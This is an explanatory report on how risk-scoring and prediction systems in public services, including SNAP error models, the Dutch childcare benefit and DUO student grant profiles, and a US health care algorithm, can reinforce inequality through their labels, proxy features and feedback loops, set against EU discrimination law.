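# How AI in public services unintentionally reinforces social values and inequalities, and what structures could reduce the risk

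## How unequal treatment can arise when nobody intends it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. A system may select benefit claims for officials to check for fraud, rank households by how poor they appear, sort job seekers into classes that get more or less support, or summarise social workers' notes about people in their care. Such systems can leave some groups worse off than others, or repeat old judgements about who deserves help, even though nobody who commissioned or built them intended this.

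This section uses the term AI broadly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, defines it in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, fits this definition easily. Older programs that follow hand-written if-then rules are a borderline case, and some specialists would not call them AI at all. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest kind. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, judged that European administrations seem to have deployed simple automated decision systems more widely than AI they developed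 themselves, which may still be experimental. Many of the systems that have caused public disputes are simple ones that take a list of facts about a person and return a number or a category.

In the survey for the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 countries reported using AI in at least one area of government. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and Germany and the United States did not take part. Fifteen of the 36 used generative AI, such as language models, to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. Of the government projects the OECD examined for *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, 57% automate or tailor services, 45% support decisions or forecasts, and 30% serve accountability and anomaly detection, including the search for improper payments. A project can fall into more than one category.

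Outsiders have limited information about how these systems treat people. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audit systems afterwards. Xenidis reports that when campaigners in France asked for the family benefits agency's current risk model, they got the source code of former models and a partly redacted list of variables. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, independent evaluations of deployed systems are still comparatively few. Most of the well-documented cases therefore came to light through a court, a journalist or an unusually open agency, and they may not be typical.

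### One application, from form to flag

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Many states already use predictive models to decide which SNAP cases to recheck. They have a strong reason to do so, because from October 2027 a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more must start paying part of the cost of benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) adapts a publicly available model of this kind and trains it on public audit data, so readers can follow a case through every step.

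Suppose a mother of two applies to renew her food benefits. A caseworker calculates her monthly amount from her pay slips and rent. Before the money goes out, a model takes several facts from her file: household size, income, deductions from income, housing costs, how close her benefit is to the maximum, and how long ago the office last approved her. Each of these is a *feature*, a piece of information the model uses as input. These features and the model's target are the ones Chohlas-Wood used.

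The model learned from past cases how to use those features. Every month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, review their files and interview them again, and establish what each household should have received. The audit determines the *label*, which is what the model has to predict. The label is "yes" if the payment differed from the correct amount by more than $56 (the 2024 figure) and "no" otherwise. Training is a search for combinations of features that went with "yes" in the past.

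For the mother of two, the model returns a probability, say 0.31, which is her *risk score*. The office has staff to review 100 of the week's 1,000 cases, so it takes the 100 with the highest scores. If the lowest of those scores is 0.28, that is the week's *threshold*. Her score is above it, so the system *flags* her case, and an experienced reviewer goes through it before she gets the money. There may be nothing wrong with her case. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 69 of every 100 households with her score had the right payment, and the reviewer can't tell from the score where to look in the other 31.

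Chohlas-Wood also simulated a newer design, in which a language model reads the documents in each file and flags specific mismatches, such as a wage on a pay slip that differs from the one the caseworker entered. Under the study's main assumptions, review by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines scores with these flags. One of those assumptions is that the model catches 80% of the errors visible in the file, and Chohlas-Wood describes the technique as largely unproven for this task.

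### Deliberate choices, unintended results

The system can fail the mother of two through an *error*, either by flagging her when her payment was right or by not flagging her when it was wrong. An auditor can later establish that the error happened. But before the model was given any data, people also chose what to predict, whom to check and which mistake is worse. These choices are *value judgements*, which an audit cannot prove false.

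Under the label's $56 tolerance, a family that gets $50 a month too little counts as correctly paid. The label also does not distinguish underpayments from overpayments, or show who caused the error, although the audit records list causes such as a caseworker's typing error or an agency's failure to use information that the household had reported. A household can therefore score high because offices tend to mishandle cases like theirs. An agency that used the same score to look for fraud would be treating its own past carelessness as a sign of dishonesty in its applicants.

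Choosing the threshold also involves a judgement. If the office lowers it, reviewers catch more wrong payments but also check more families who were paid correctly. In practice, the office often sets the threshold according to how many staff are available, and then nobody may notice that there was a judgement to make.

Unequal treatment is *unintentional* here when the design choices are deliberate but the unequal result is not their aim. According to Xenidis, developers can inadvertently harm a group through choices such as the target, the predictors, the type of model and the threshold. Research that Xenidis cites suggests that the category of "risk" in welfare fraud scoring reflects stereotypes about people in poverty that are deeply entrenched in the forms and routines of welfare offices. A developer who builds on those forms carries the stereotypes into the system without any ill will.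 Something similar happened in an American health programme that used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need.

Leaving ethnicity, sex and other sensitive facts out of the features prevents less discrimination than one might expect, because other features can act as *proxies*, measurable things that stand in for the missing ones. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, warns in its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) that discrimination can rest on seemingly neutral information that correlates with a protected characteristic.

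*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (Helwegen, Louizos and Forré, 2020) describes research models trained on 94,274 profiles of welfare recipients in the Netherlands, half of whom a municipality had ordered to repay benefits. When ethnicity was an input, the model marked people of western and non-western background as unlawful recipients at rates 5.1 percentage points apart. Without ethnicity, the gap was still 3.6 points and accuracy stayed at 66.8%. Also excluding every feature that ethnicity might influence reduced the gap to 2.3 points, but accuracy fell to 58.6%, on a sample where random guessing would score 50%. The gaps varied by about a point between runs, so their exact size deserves little weight, but when only ethnicity was removed, the other inputs clearly still carried information about it.

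### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. The EU's race equality law, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), covers social security and healthcare among other fields. It defines *direct discrimination* as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Other directives apply the same distinction to sex, age, disability and further characteristics, though not in every field.

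*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between direct and indirect discrimination with a rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule does not mention sex, but it excludes a large majority of women, and the EU's Court of Justice treated it as indirect discrimination. Under EU law, neither form depends on moral wrongdoing, so lack of intent is no defence.

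With a few exceptions, an agency cannot justify direct discrimination, but it can justify an indirect disadvantage if its aim is legitimate and no less discriminatory means would achieve it. A benefits agency would presumably argue that it wants to prevent wrong payments and that its model predicts them accurately. Weerts and colleagues point out that a court may accept accuracy as a justification, which is a problem where the labels are skewed, because a model can then appear accurate by reproducing the skew.

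The law also leaves gaps. The race directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and the EU's equality directives do not protect people on grounds of income or social background. A system that singles out the poor may therefore deepen inequality without breaking any of these directives. The law gives engineers no numerical target either. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet an employment rule, and the Court did not think the women's share was considerably smaller. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, a 2020 study of the Court's decisions, concluded that no statistical measure yet reliably captures the European idea of discrimination, which depends on context. An agency can still use statistics to decide where to look for discrimination.

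### Counting the mistakes

A *confusion matrix* sorts cases into four cells, by whether the system flagged them and whether there was anything to find. Here are invented figures for two groups of 1,000 claimants each.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, claim in error (true positive) | 80 | 30 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong (false positive) | 120 | 45 |
| Not flagged, claim in error (false negative) | 120 | 70 |
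| Not flagged, nothing wrong (true negative) | 680 | 855 |
| Base rate | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
| Share flagged | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | 75 of 1,000 = 7.5% |
| False positive rate | 120 of 800 = 15% | 45 of 900 = 5% |
| False discovery rate | 120 of 200 = 60% | 45 of 75 = 60% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here an error in the claim. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with correct claims whom the system flags. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people whose claims are correct. For group 1, both rates are calculated from the same 120 wrongly flagged people, but divided by different totals.

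With these figures the agency could truthfully report that its flags are equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of them are false alarms in each. A blameless claimant in group 1 could reply, just as truthfully, that the system is three times as likely to flag her as a blameless claimant in group 2. *Statistical parity* is a third yardstick and ignores errors altogether. It requires the system to flag every group at the same rate:

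P(flag | group 1) = P(flag | group 2)

The system in the table fails this measure, at 20% against 7.5%. When base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect model cannot in general satisfy all such measures at once. Amsterdam ran into this conflict when it tried to build a fair welfare check.

How to respond to a difference in base rates depends largely on its cause. Weerts and colleagues distinguish two explanations for such a skew. The data may measure reality badly, or they may accurately record an unequal reality. In the first situation, officials may have checked group 1 more often and so recorded more of its errors. In the second, people in group 1 may make more mistakes on the form because they do more irregular work, with pay that changes every week. Helwegen and colleagues observe that most people accept a statistical correction in the first situation, but that its justification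 is less clear in the second. An agency often cannot tell which situation it is in, because it knows only about the errors it found in the files it checked.

### How old checks steer new ones

In a hypothetical case, an agency can check 200 people across two groups of 1,000, both with a true error rate of 10%. Following an old hunch, it checks 150 people from the first group and 50 from the second, picked at random within each group. It finds 15 errors in the first group and 5 in the second.

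Now the agency trains a model on its records, which count everyone who wasn't checked as error-free. The records show errors for 15 of the 1,000 people in the first group (1.5%) and 5 of the 1,000 in the second (0.5%), so the model rates the first group as three times as risky. If the agency divides next year's 200 checks in proportion to that risk, it again checks 150 people in the first group and 50 in the second, finds about 15 and 5 errors, and takes the result as confirmation. This is a *feedback loop*, in which past selections produce the data used to justify the next ones. The disparity could be even greater if the agency checked the 200 people with the highest scores, because all of them could be in the first group.

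The records would expose the mistake, since 15 errors in 150 checks and 5 errors in 50 checks are both error rates of 10%. The threefold difference appears only because the model divides the errors by everyone, not just the people the agency checked. Helwegen and colleagues labelled their Dutch data in this way, counting everyone without a repayment claim as lawful, and acknowledged that some of those people should have had the opposite label. The Council of Europe's guidance on social services, *Non-Discrimination and Equality*, describes a related danger: a fraud detector trained on data dominated by certain groups is likely to base its risk profiles on characteristics such as low socio-economic status or an immigrant background.

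*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police patrols as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day a ball is drawn at random to decide where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. When the two crime rates are equal, the long-run share of visits to each neighbourhood is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. Starting from 15 red and 5 black, the red neighbourhood's share averages 75%, and running the system longer does not bring that average closer to an even split. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer is eventually sent to the neighbourhood with the higher rate almost every time. Including crimes that residents report reduces the effect but does not remove it. The model has only one officer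 and uses no information except counts, so it does not estimate how strong the effect would be in a real welfare office.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) states that such a loop arises only if the new training data depend on the system's own decisions. An officer who visited a randomly chosen neighbourhood each day would in time learn the true rates. SNAP auditors likewise draw households at random, whatever their risk scores. The scores can still affect the audit data, because an error that a reviewer corrects before payment no longer appears in the audit. But this makes the most heavily reviewed households look lower-risk than they were, which counteracts the loop.

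Governments have tried or proposed several safeguards against these effects. These include human review, testing and prior impact assessment, which the Council of Europe recommends, as well as fairness requirements in a model's design and random checks instead of risk profiles.

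## Nationality and its proxies in Dutch fraud profiles

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of registered childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so a family may have to pay some of it back. In 2018 the Dutch public learned that the authority had been accusing parents of fraud over small mistakes and reclaiming sums that many could not repay. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the number of falsely accused parents in the tens of thousands. The report focuses on the risk model that selected applications for checking, and describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The law, the officials who applied it and a series of manual investigations also did harm.

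### What the model scored

From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority's benefits department ran its risk classification model every month before paying out childcare and rent benefits. The junior finance minister responsible for benefits told parliament that staff had built the model from thousands of applications that colleagues had already checked by hand, each labelled "correct" or "incorrect" (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The program looked for features that separated the two groups, then gave every new application, and every requested change to an existing one, a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Each month, reviewers checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed.

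For childcare benefit, the features included income, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, the number of children and the distance between home and nursery. Another feature was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Applicants with Dutch nationality counted as a "yes", even if they had a second nationality. All others, whether Swedish or Ghanaian, counted as a "no", which raised their score. Citizenship alone could not push an application to the top, because a high score required several unfavourable features.

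Officials had two reasons for including nationality in the model. Around the time they designed it, a criminal group had brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Staff had also noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. The second reason deserves to be taken seriously, since the model was meant to predict mistakes and people who read little Dutch presumably make more of them on a Dutch form. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the feature as early as 2013. After hearing the department's explanation, he concluded that the selection rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect.

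The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged the feature more harshly in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), finding its use unnecessary, disproportionate and discriminatory. Nationality is legitimately relevant to a benefit decision because a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but none of the model's features recorded whether a foreign applicant was lawfully resident. The department used citizenship only to estimate the chance of an error. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly for this feature.

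The department dropped citizenship from the childcare model in October 2018 because, when staff retrained the model, the feature no longer helped to predict errors. The state secretary thought that clearer guidance on the website, some of it in other languages, might have contributed to this change. If so, the application process had caused part of foreign applicants' higher risk of errors, and a better process could reduce that risk without delaying anyone's payment.

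Another feature connected with nationality measured how long ago an applicant had received a citizen service number, which people who grow up in the Netherlands have from childhood and immigrants get after they arrive. According to the model's documentation, as described in a later letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), this feature was meant to determine how long someone had been in the country. So staff had deliberately included a proxy for immigration, and deleting only the citizenship question would not have removed it.

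The same letter compares the roughly 79,000 people whom officials checked after a flag between 2014 and 2019 with everyone who received the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Some of this would occur without any bias, because families with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so have more money at stake in an error. But the state secretary did not rule out that the model was biased.

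### From a flag to a debt

A flag delayed payment. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, while people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount. A reviewer examined the flagged application without knowing its score or why it was flagged, and could ask for documents such as contracts and proof of payment. The model did not itself determine whether anyone had committed fraud or owed money.

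In 60% to 70% of flagged applications, officials reduced or stopped the benefit. This did not necessarily mean that the application was wrong. The benefits department's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), includes a sample of 600 flagged childcare applications. Officials had asked 448 of these applicants for information. Of the 221 who did not answer or answered incompletely, only 71 got a reminder. The state secretary acknowledged that officials wrongly corrected benefits when documents did not arrive or the office failed to record them properly.

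These mistakes could also affect the model, because the department fed the reviewed cases back into it as new examples. A payslip that the office had lost could become evidence that people like this applicant file incorrect claims. Staff also added some randomly selected applications, which is a sensible way to counter a feedback loop. But random selection does not help much if the labels are wrong, and reviewers presumably labelled these cases under the same strict rules.

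Those rules caused much of the financial damage. Until the end of 2019, officials could stop the benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of the legally required contribution. According to Amnesty International, the authority could reclaim everything a family had received over a missing signature on the childcare contract.

Suppose a year of childcare cost €15,000. The state reimbursed the poorest families for up to 96% of the cost, so a poor family could receive €14,400 and had to pay the remaining €600 itself. If it paid €100 too little, officials could demand the whole €14,400 back. A high-income family was reimbursed for 33.3% of its costs and would have owed about €5,000 for the same kind of mistake. The rule did not mention income, but it produced the largest debts for the poorest families.

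If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and wanted more than €3,000 back, they also recorded by default, without checking, that the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence. These parents could not repay in instalments. Both families in the illustration would be over the €3,000 limit. Amnesty adds that the authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusation was correct.

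### Searches by nationality

Some officials also used nationality to look for fraud without any model. From 2013, a joint team of the tax authority investigated people suspected of organising benefits fraud, often owners of childcare agencies. When the team received a tip, staff routinely pulled data on the parents involved, including their nationalities, because they saw a shared background within a group as a possible sign of organised abuse.

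In two cases from 2014 the benefits department went further. The first began with 120 to 150 people whose tax returns contained false deductions for donations. The returns came from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and investigators suspected that these people were being exploited. The department responded by retrieving data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why a tip about at most 150 people had led to such a broad search. The department's own review found no clear link between nationality and misuse.

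A month later the department did the same with 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again. It considered 246 of the applicants risky and decided to send them letters. The tax authority later conceded it had gone too far in its hunt for fraud.

Staff on these investigations occasionally looked up the model's risk scores for people named in a tip. Nationality could then count against a parent twice, because the investigators looked at it directly and it had also raised the score they consulted.

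### The victims, and the model's share

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and in January 2021 the government resigned. About 69,500 parents applied for recognition as victims before registration closed at the end of 2023. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000. According to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the average after a full assessment is about €40,400, and the state had paid more than €1.7 billion in such compensation by the end of 2025, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government said that 97% had received the outcome of their full assessment, and that the state had cancelled the public debts of nearly all parents who fell into debt during the affair.

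Further compensation for parents with larger losses is slow. In October 2026 the state secretary told parliament, in *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), that the target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 was under pressure. Hart van Nederland reported in *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen* (2026) that one foundation handling these claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675. The total cost may also rise. In their parliamentary questions of 3 December, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a new ruling that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

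The number of genuine victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated* (2026) reports that the newspaper NRC concluded the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. NRC based this on conversations with seven closely involved people and on internal emails and memos.

The model did not select most of the victims of the childcare scandal. According to the department's 2024 study, it flagged almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. These came from just over 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the scandal. That is 13% of the 42,000 victims. If NRC is right that only about 22,000 were genuine victims, the share could be as high as 25%. A parent who was flagged once may also have got into trouble through a different check.

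The study also asked whether officials treated flagged people more harshly than people selected in other ways, and found no sign that they did. For childcare benefit, officials sent reminders more often after a flag, to 71 of 221 people who had not fully replied, against 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The department's own staff carried out the file review, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable. Still, the finding is plausible, since officials applied the same strict rules to everyone. It means that the model affected who had to face those rules, and single parents, poor families and foreigners faced them more often than others.

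### A student profile without ethnicity

Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency, known by its Dutch initials DUO, used a risk profile to find students who claimed the larger grant while living with their parents. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that the profile had three criteria: the type of education, the student's age and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. It did not include nationality or ethnicity.

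Vocational students scored as riskier than those in higher education, and students at the lowest vocational levels scored highest. DUO's caseworkers then manually chose which students to investigate, using further criteria such as the size of the home relative to the number of people living in it. Investigators could visit unannounced and question neighbours. If they decided a student had cheated, DUO reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

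After journalists reported signs of discrimination in 2023, the education minister suspended the system and commissioned outside research. All three criteria correlated with migration background. The profile classed students with a non-European migration background as high or very high risk more often than other students, and as low risk less often. The caseworkers' own criteria probably added to the difference, and these students were over-represented among those who received a home visit.

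Distance is the easiest criterion to defend. A student registered three streets from her mother could well be living with her, while a student registered 150 kilometres away, in the city where she attends lectures, almost certainly isn't. Even a sensible criterion can treat groups unequally, as an example with invented figures shows. In two groups of 1,000 students each, a profile flags everyone who lives close to their parents, which is 200 students in the first group and 400 in the second. If 10% of the flagged students in each group are misusing the grant, the false discovery rate is 90% in both groups, but investigators visit 180 blameless students from the first group and 360 from the second.

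DUO did not use ethnicity in this example, so it had no ethnicity variable to remove. It could have dropped distance, but it would have lost what may be its best indicator of fraud, and education and age would still have produced some of the difference between groups. Helwegen and colleagues had found the same trade-off in Dutch welfare data.

Amnesty reports that the profile's designers relied on their experience and "common sense", and that DUO never substantiated or evaluated it. The criteria may have worked, but without an evaluation DUO could hardly justify the disadvantage they caused. Amnesty also objects to the scoring of vocational students, because it casts suspicion on a group that already has lower incomes and poorer health. The government has not explicitly acknowledged that form of discrimination.

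In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. In October a court annulled DUO's decision against one student because she had been selected using a discriminatory profile. The following month the minister reversed every decision that had resulted from the system and promised repayment, for which the ministry set aside about €61 million for more than 10,000 current and former students. This was quicker than the childcare compensation, probably in part because DUO did not have to establish case by case who had been living at home. The minister also planned to bring back risk-based checks in a new form, but a Dutch State Commission has since called for an end to profiling.

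### Caseworkers' impressions as data

The proxies in the student profile were facts, such as an address or a date of birth. Rotterdam also used caseworkers' opinions. Until 2021, the city scored people on welfare with a model that had 315 features, some of which came from caseworkers' notes on a person's appearance and command of Dutch. The model used these opinions as numbers, in the same way as a person's age. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained and analysed the model in 2023.

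Researchers have also found norms about motherhood in the model's categories. These norms are harder to find than a citizenship question because they enter the data before anyone designs a model. If an office records a woman's family situation to judge whether she is available for work, the record already reflects a view of how a mother on benefits should live. Amsterdam later tried to avoid such features in its own welfare model, Smart Check.

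### How far "unintentional" fits

The student profile is a good example of unintentional bias, at least at first. DUO's designers wanted to find students who lived at home, and nothing in Amnesty's account suggests that they were targeting students with a migration background. Over the years, however, employees and lawyers raised concerns about bias, and DUO did not investigate them properly, so it can't keep calling the result an accident.

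The word "unintentional" fits the citizenship feature much less well, because all the feature did was raise foreigners' risk scores. But the officials did not intend the ruin that followed for some families. They believed that the difference in risk was real, and they wanted to catch errors early so that parents would not face large repayments later. Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling and argues that the choice of feature reveals an assumption that people of certain nationalities are more likely to commit fraud or crime.

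There is evidence for both readings. In the officials' favour, the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and the department removed the feature once it stopped predicting errors. But they added it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud, which was the work of an organised gang and is very little evidence of whether an ordinary foreign parent will fill in a form correctly. By then describing the feature as a predictor of innocent mistakes, the officials confused two different risks, and a later parliamentary inquiry criticised the department for this.

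Staff who searched for Ghanaian applicants knew they were choosing people by nationality, even if they meant to protect some of them from exploitation, so the search cannot usefully be called unintentional.

A search for prejudiced officials would probably have missed much of what went wrong with the model. The department regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money the checks brought in. But by the state secretary's account, it did not really examine what kind of people the model was selecting until the end of 2019, and it never used the model after that.

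## An American health programme that used cost to measure need

The Dutch fraud profiles treated groups unequally mainly because of their features. The label can have the same effect even when race is not among the features. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this in commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much patients' care would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, and as a result it underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

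This case only partly concerns public services, since a company built the software and the researchers studied it at an academic hospital. But 28.8% of the sample had Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers people over 65, and government agencies develop and use similar algorithms. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

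### Why the developer chose cost

The extra care came from a "high-risk care management" programme. A dedicated team of nurses coordinated treatment for patients with several serious illnesses, who also got additional appointments with a primary care doctor. Places were limited because the programme was expensive.

Ideally, a hospital would give the places to the patients who would benefit most. It can't observe this benefit directly, because it never sees how the same patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most.

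There were reasons for the second assumption. Sick people generally receive more care, and insurance claims record the cost of that care for every patient, whereas health has no single agreed measure. The industry's algorithms also usually predicted cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

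The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in one year from the previous year's insurance claims. It used age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. For others in roughly the top 45%, the software prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them. A high score therefore worked in the patient's favour, unlike a high score in the Dutch systems.

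### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Two invented patients, Carol and Denise, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and depression. Carol has a salaried job and lives near the hospital, so she sees a specialist for each condition, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Denise loses pay when she takes time off and lives two bus rides from the hospital, so she misses many appointments, and her care costs $8,000.

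The model predicts next year's costs exactly: $12,000 for Carol and $8,000 for Denise. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, Carol gets a nurse and Denise doesn't. Denise's care costs $2,000 per condition, so she would need a fifth condition to qualify, while Carol qualifies with four. A better cost model would not help Denise, because the predictions are already correct. The model doesn't use race, but if Black patients are more often in Denise's position, it will understate illness among Black patients as a group.

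To see whether something like this happened in practice, Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Their main test was *calibration*, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. For cost, the condition is:

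E[cost | score, Black] = E[cost | score, White]

The algorithm came close to meeting it. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The condition did not hold when illness replaced cost as the measure. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

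Both results are possible because the hospital system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Among those with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

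Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. The researchers point to barriers that earlier studies found, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The study of the algorithm did not establish how much each barrier contributed.

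Comparing selection rates would have missed the problem and could even have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who automatically qualified, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. They were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, which would have justified an even larger share.

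The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study's abstract describes this share as the percentage of Black patients "receiving additional help", which is misleading because many patients who qualified never enrolled. The simulation also used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that would not be available to a model making predictions in advance, so the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a result new software could achieve.

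### What a different label changed

The researchers then trained three models that excluded race and differed only in the label they predicted. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted *avoidable cost*, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The researchers tested each model on patients who were not in its training data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

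| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubled between the first model and the third, even though the patients, features and training method stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of label alone can create inequality.

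A count of chronic conditions may also understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they had less access to care.

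The hospital's doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score level would have made the share 18.3%, and by the study's significance test the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgement alone.

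The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the existing model but replaced its label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

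The company's response was unusually constructive, and the fix needed no new statistical technique. The company and the researchers planned to include a better label in a later version of the product. The 84% figure comes from a recalculation on stored data, so it does not show whether more Black patients got a nurse or whether their health improved.

### If the aim is to save money

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers predict cost because they want to reduce total spending. For them, cost is the target itself, not a proxy. An insurer that wants to know next year's bill should predict cost, and an accurate forecast that Denise will cost less than Carol gives it the information it needs. Obermeyer and colleagues also consider the developer's choice reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money and the patients with the highest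 future costs might offer the largest savings.

But the programme may not be able to reduce an expensive patient's costs. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care. An agency that wants savings should therefore focus mainly on avoidable costs. The total-cost model's top group accounted for 18.7% of these. The top group of the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for almost as much, 18.2%, and included nearly twice as many Black patients. The model trained on avoidable costs reached 21.5%, so total cost was probably not the best label even for saving money.

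In other programmes the two aims may conflict more sharply. An agency might find that it saves the most by helping people who already use a lot of care, while the sickest people are those who struggle to get any. A statistician can calculate how many patients each label would include, but whether to give priority to savings or to illness is a policy choice. Whoever chooses the label makes that choice, even if they regard it as technical. The same issue arises when an employment service scores job seekers by their chances of finding work, as Austria's did.

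### Later checks on similar tools

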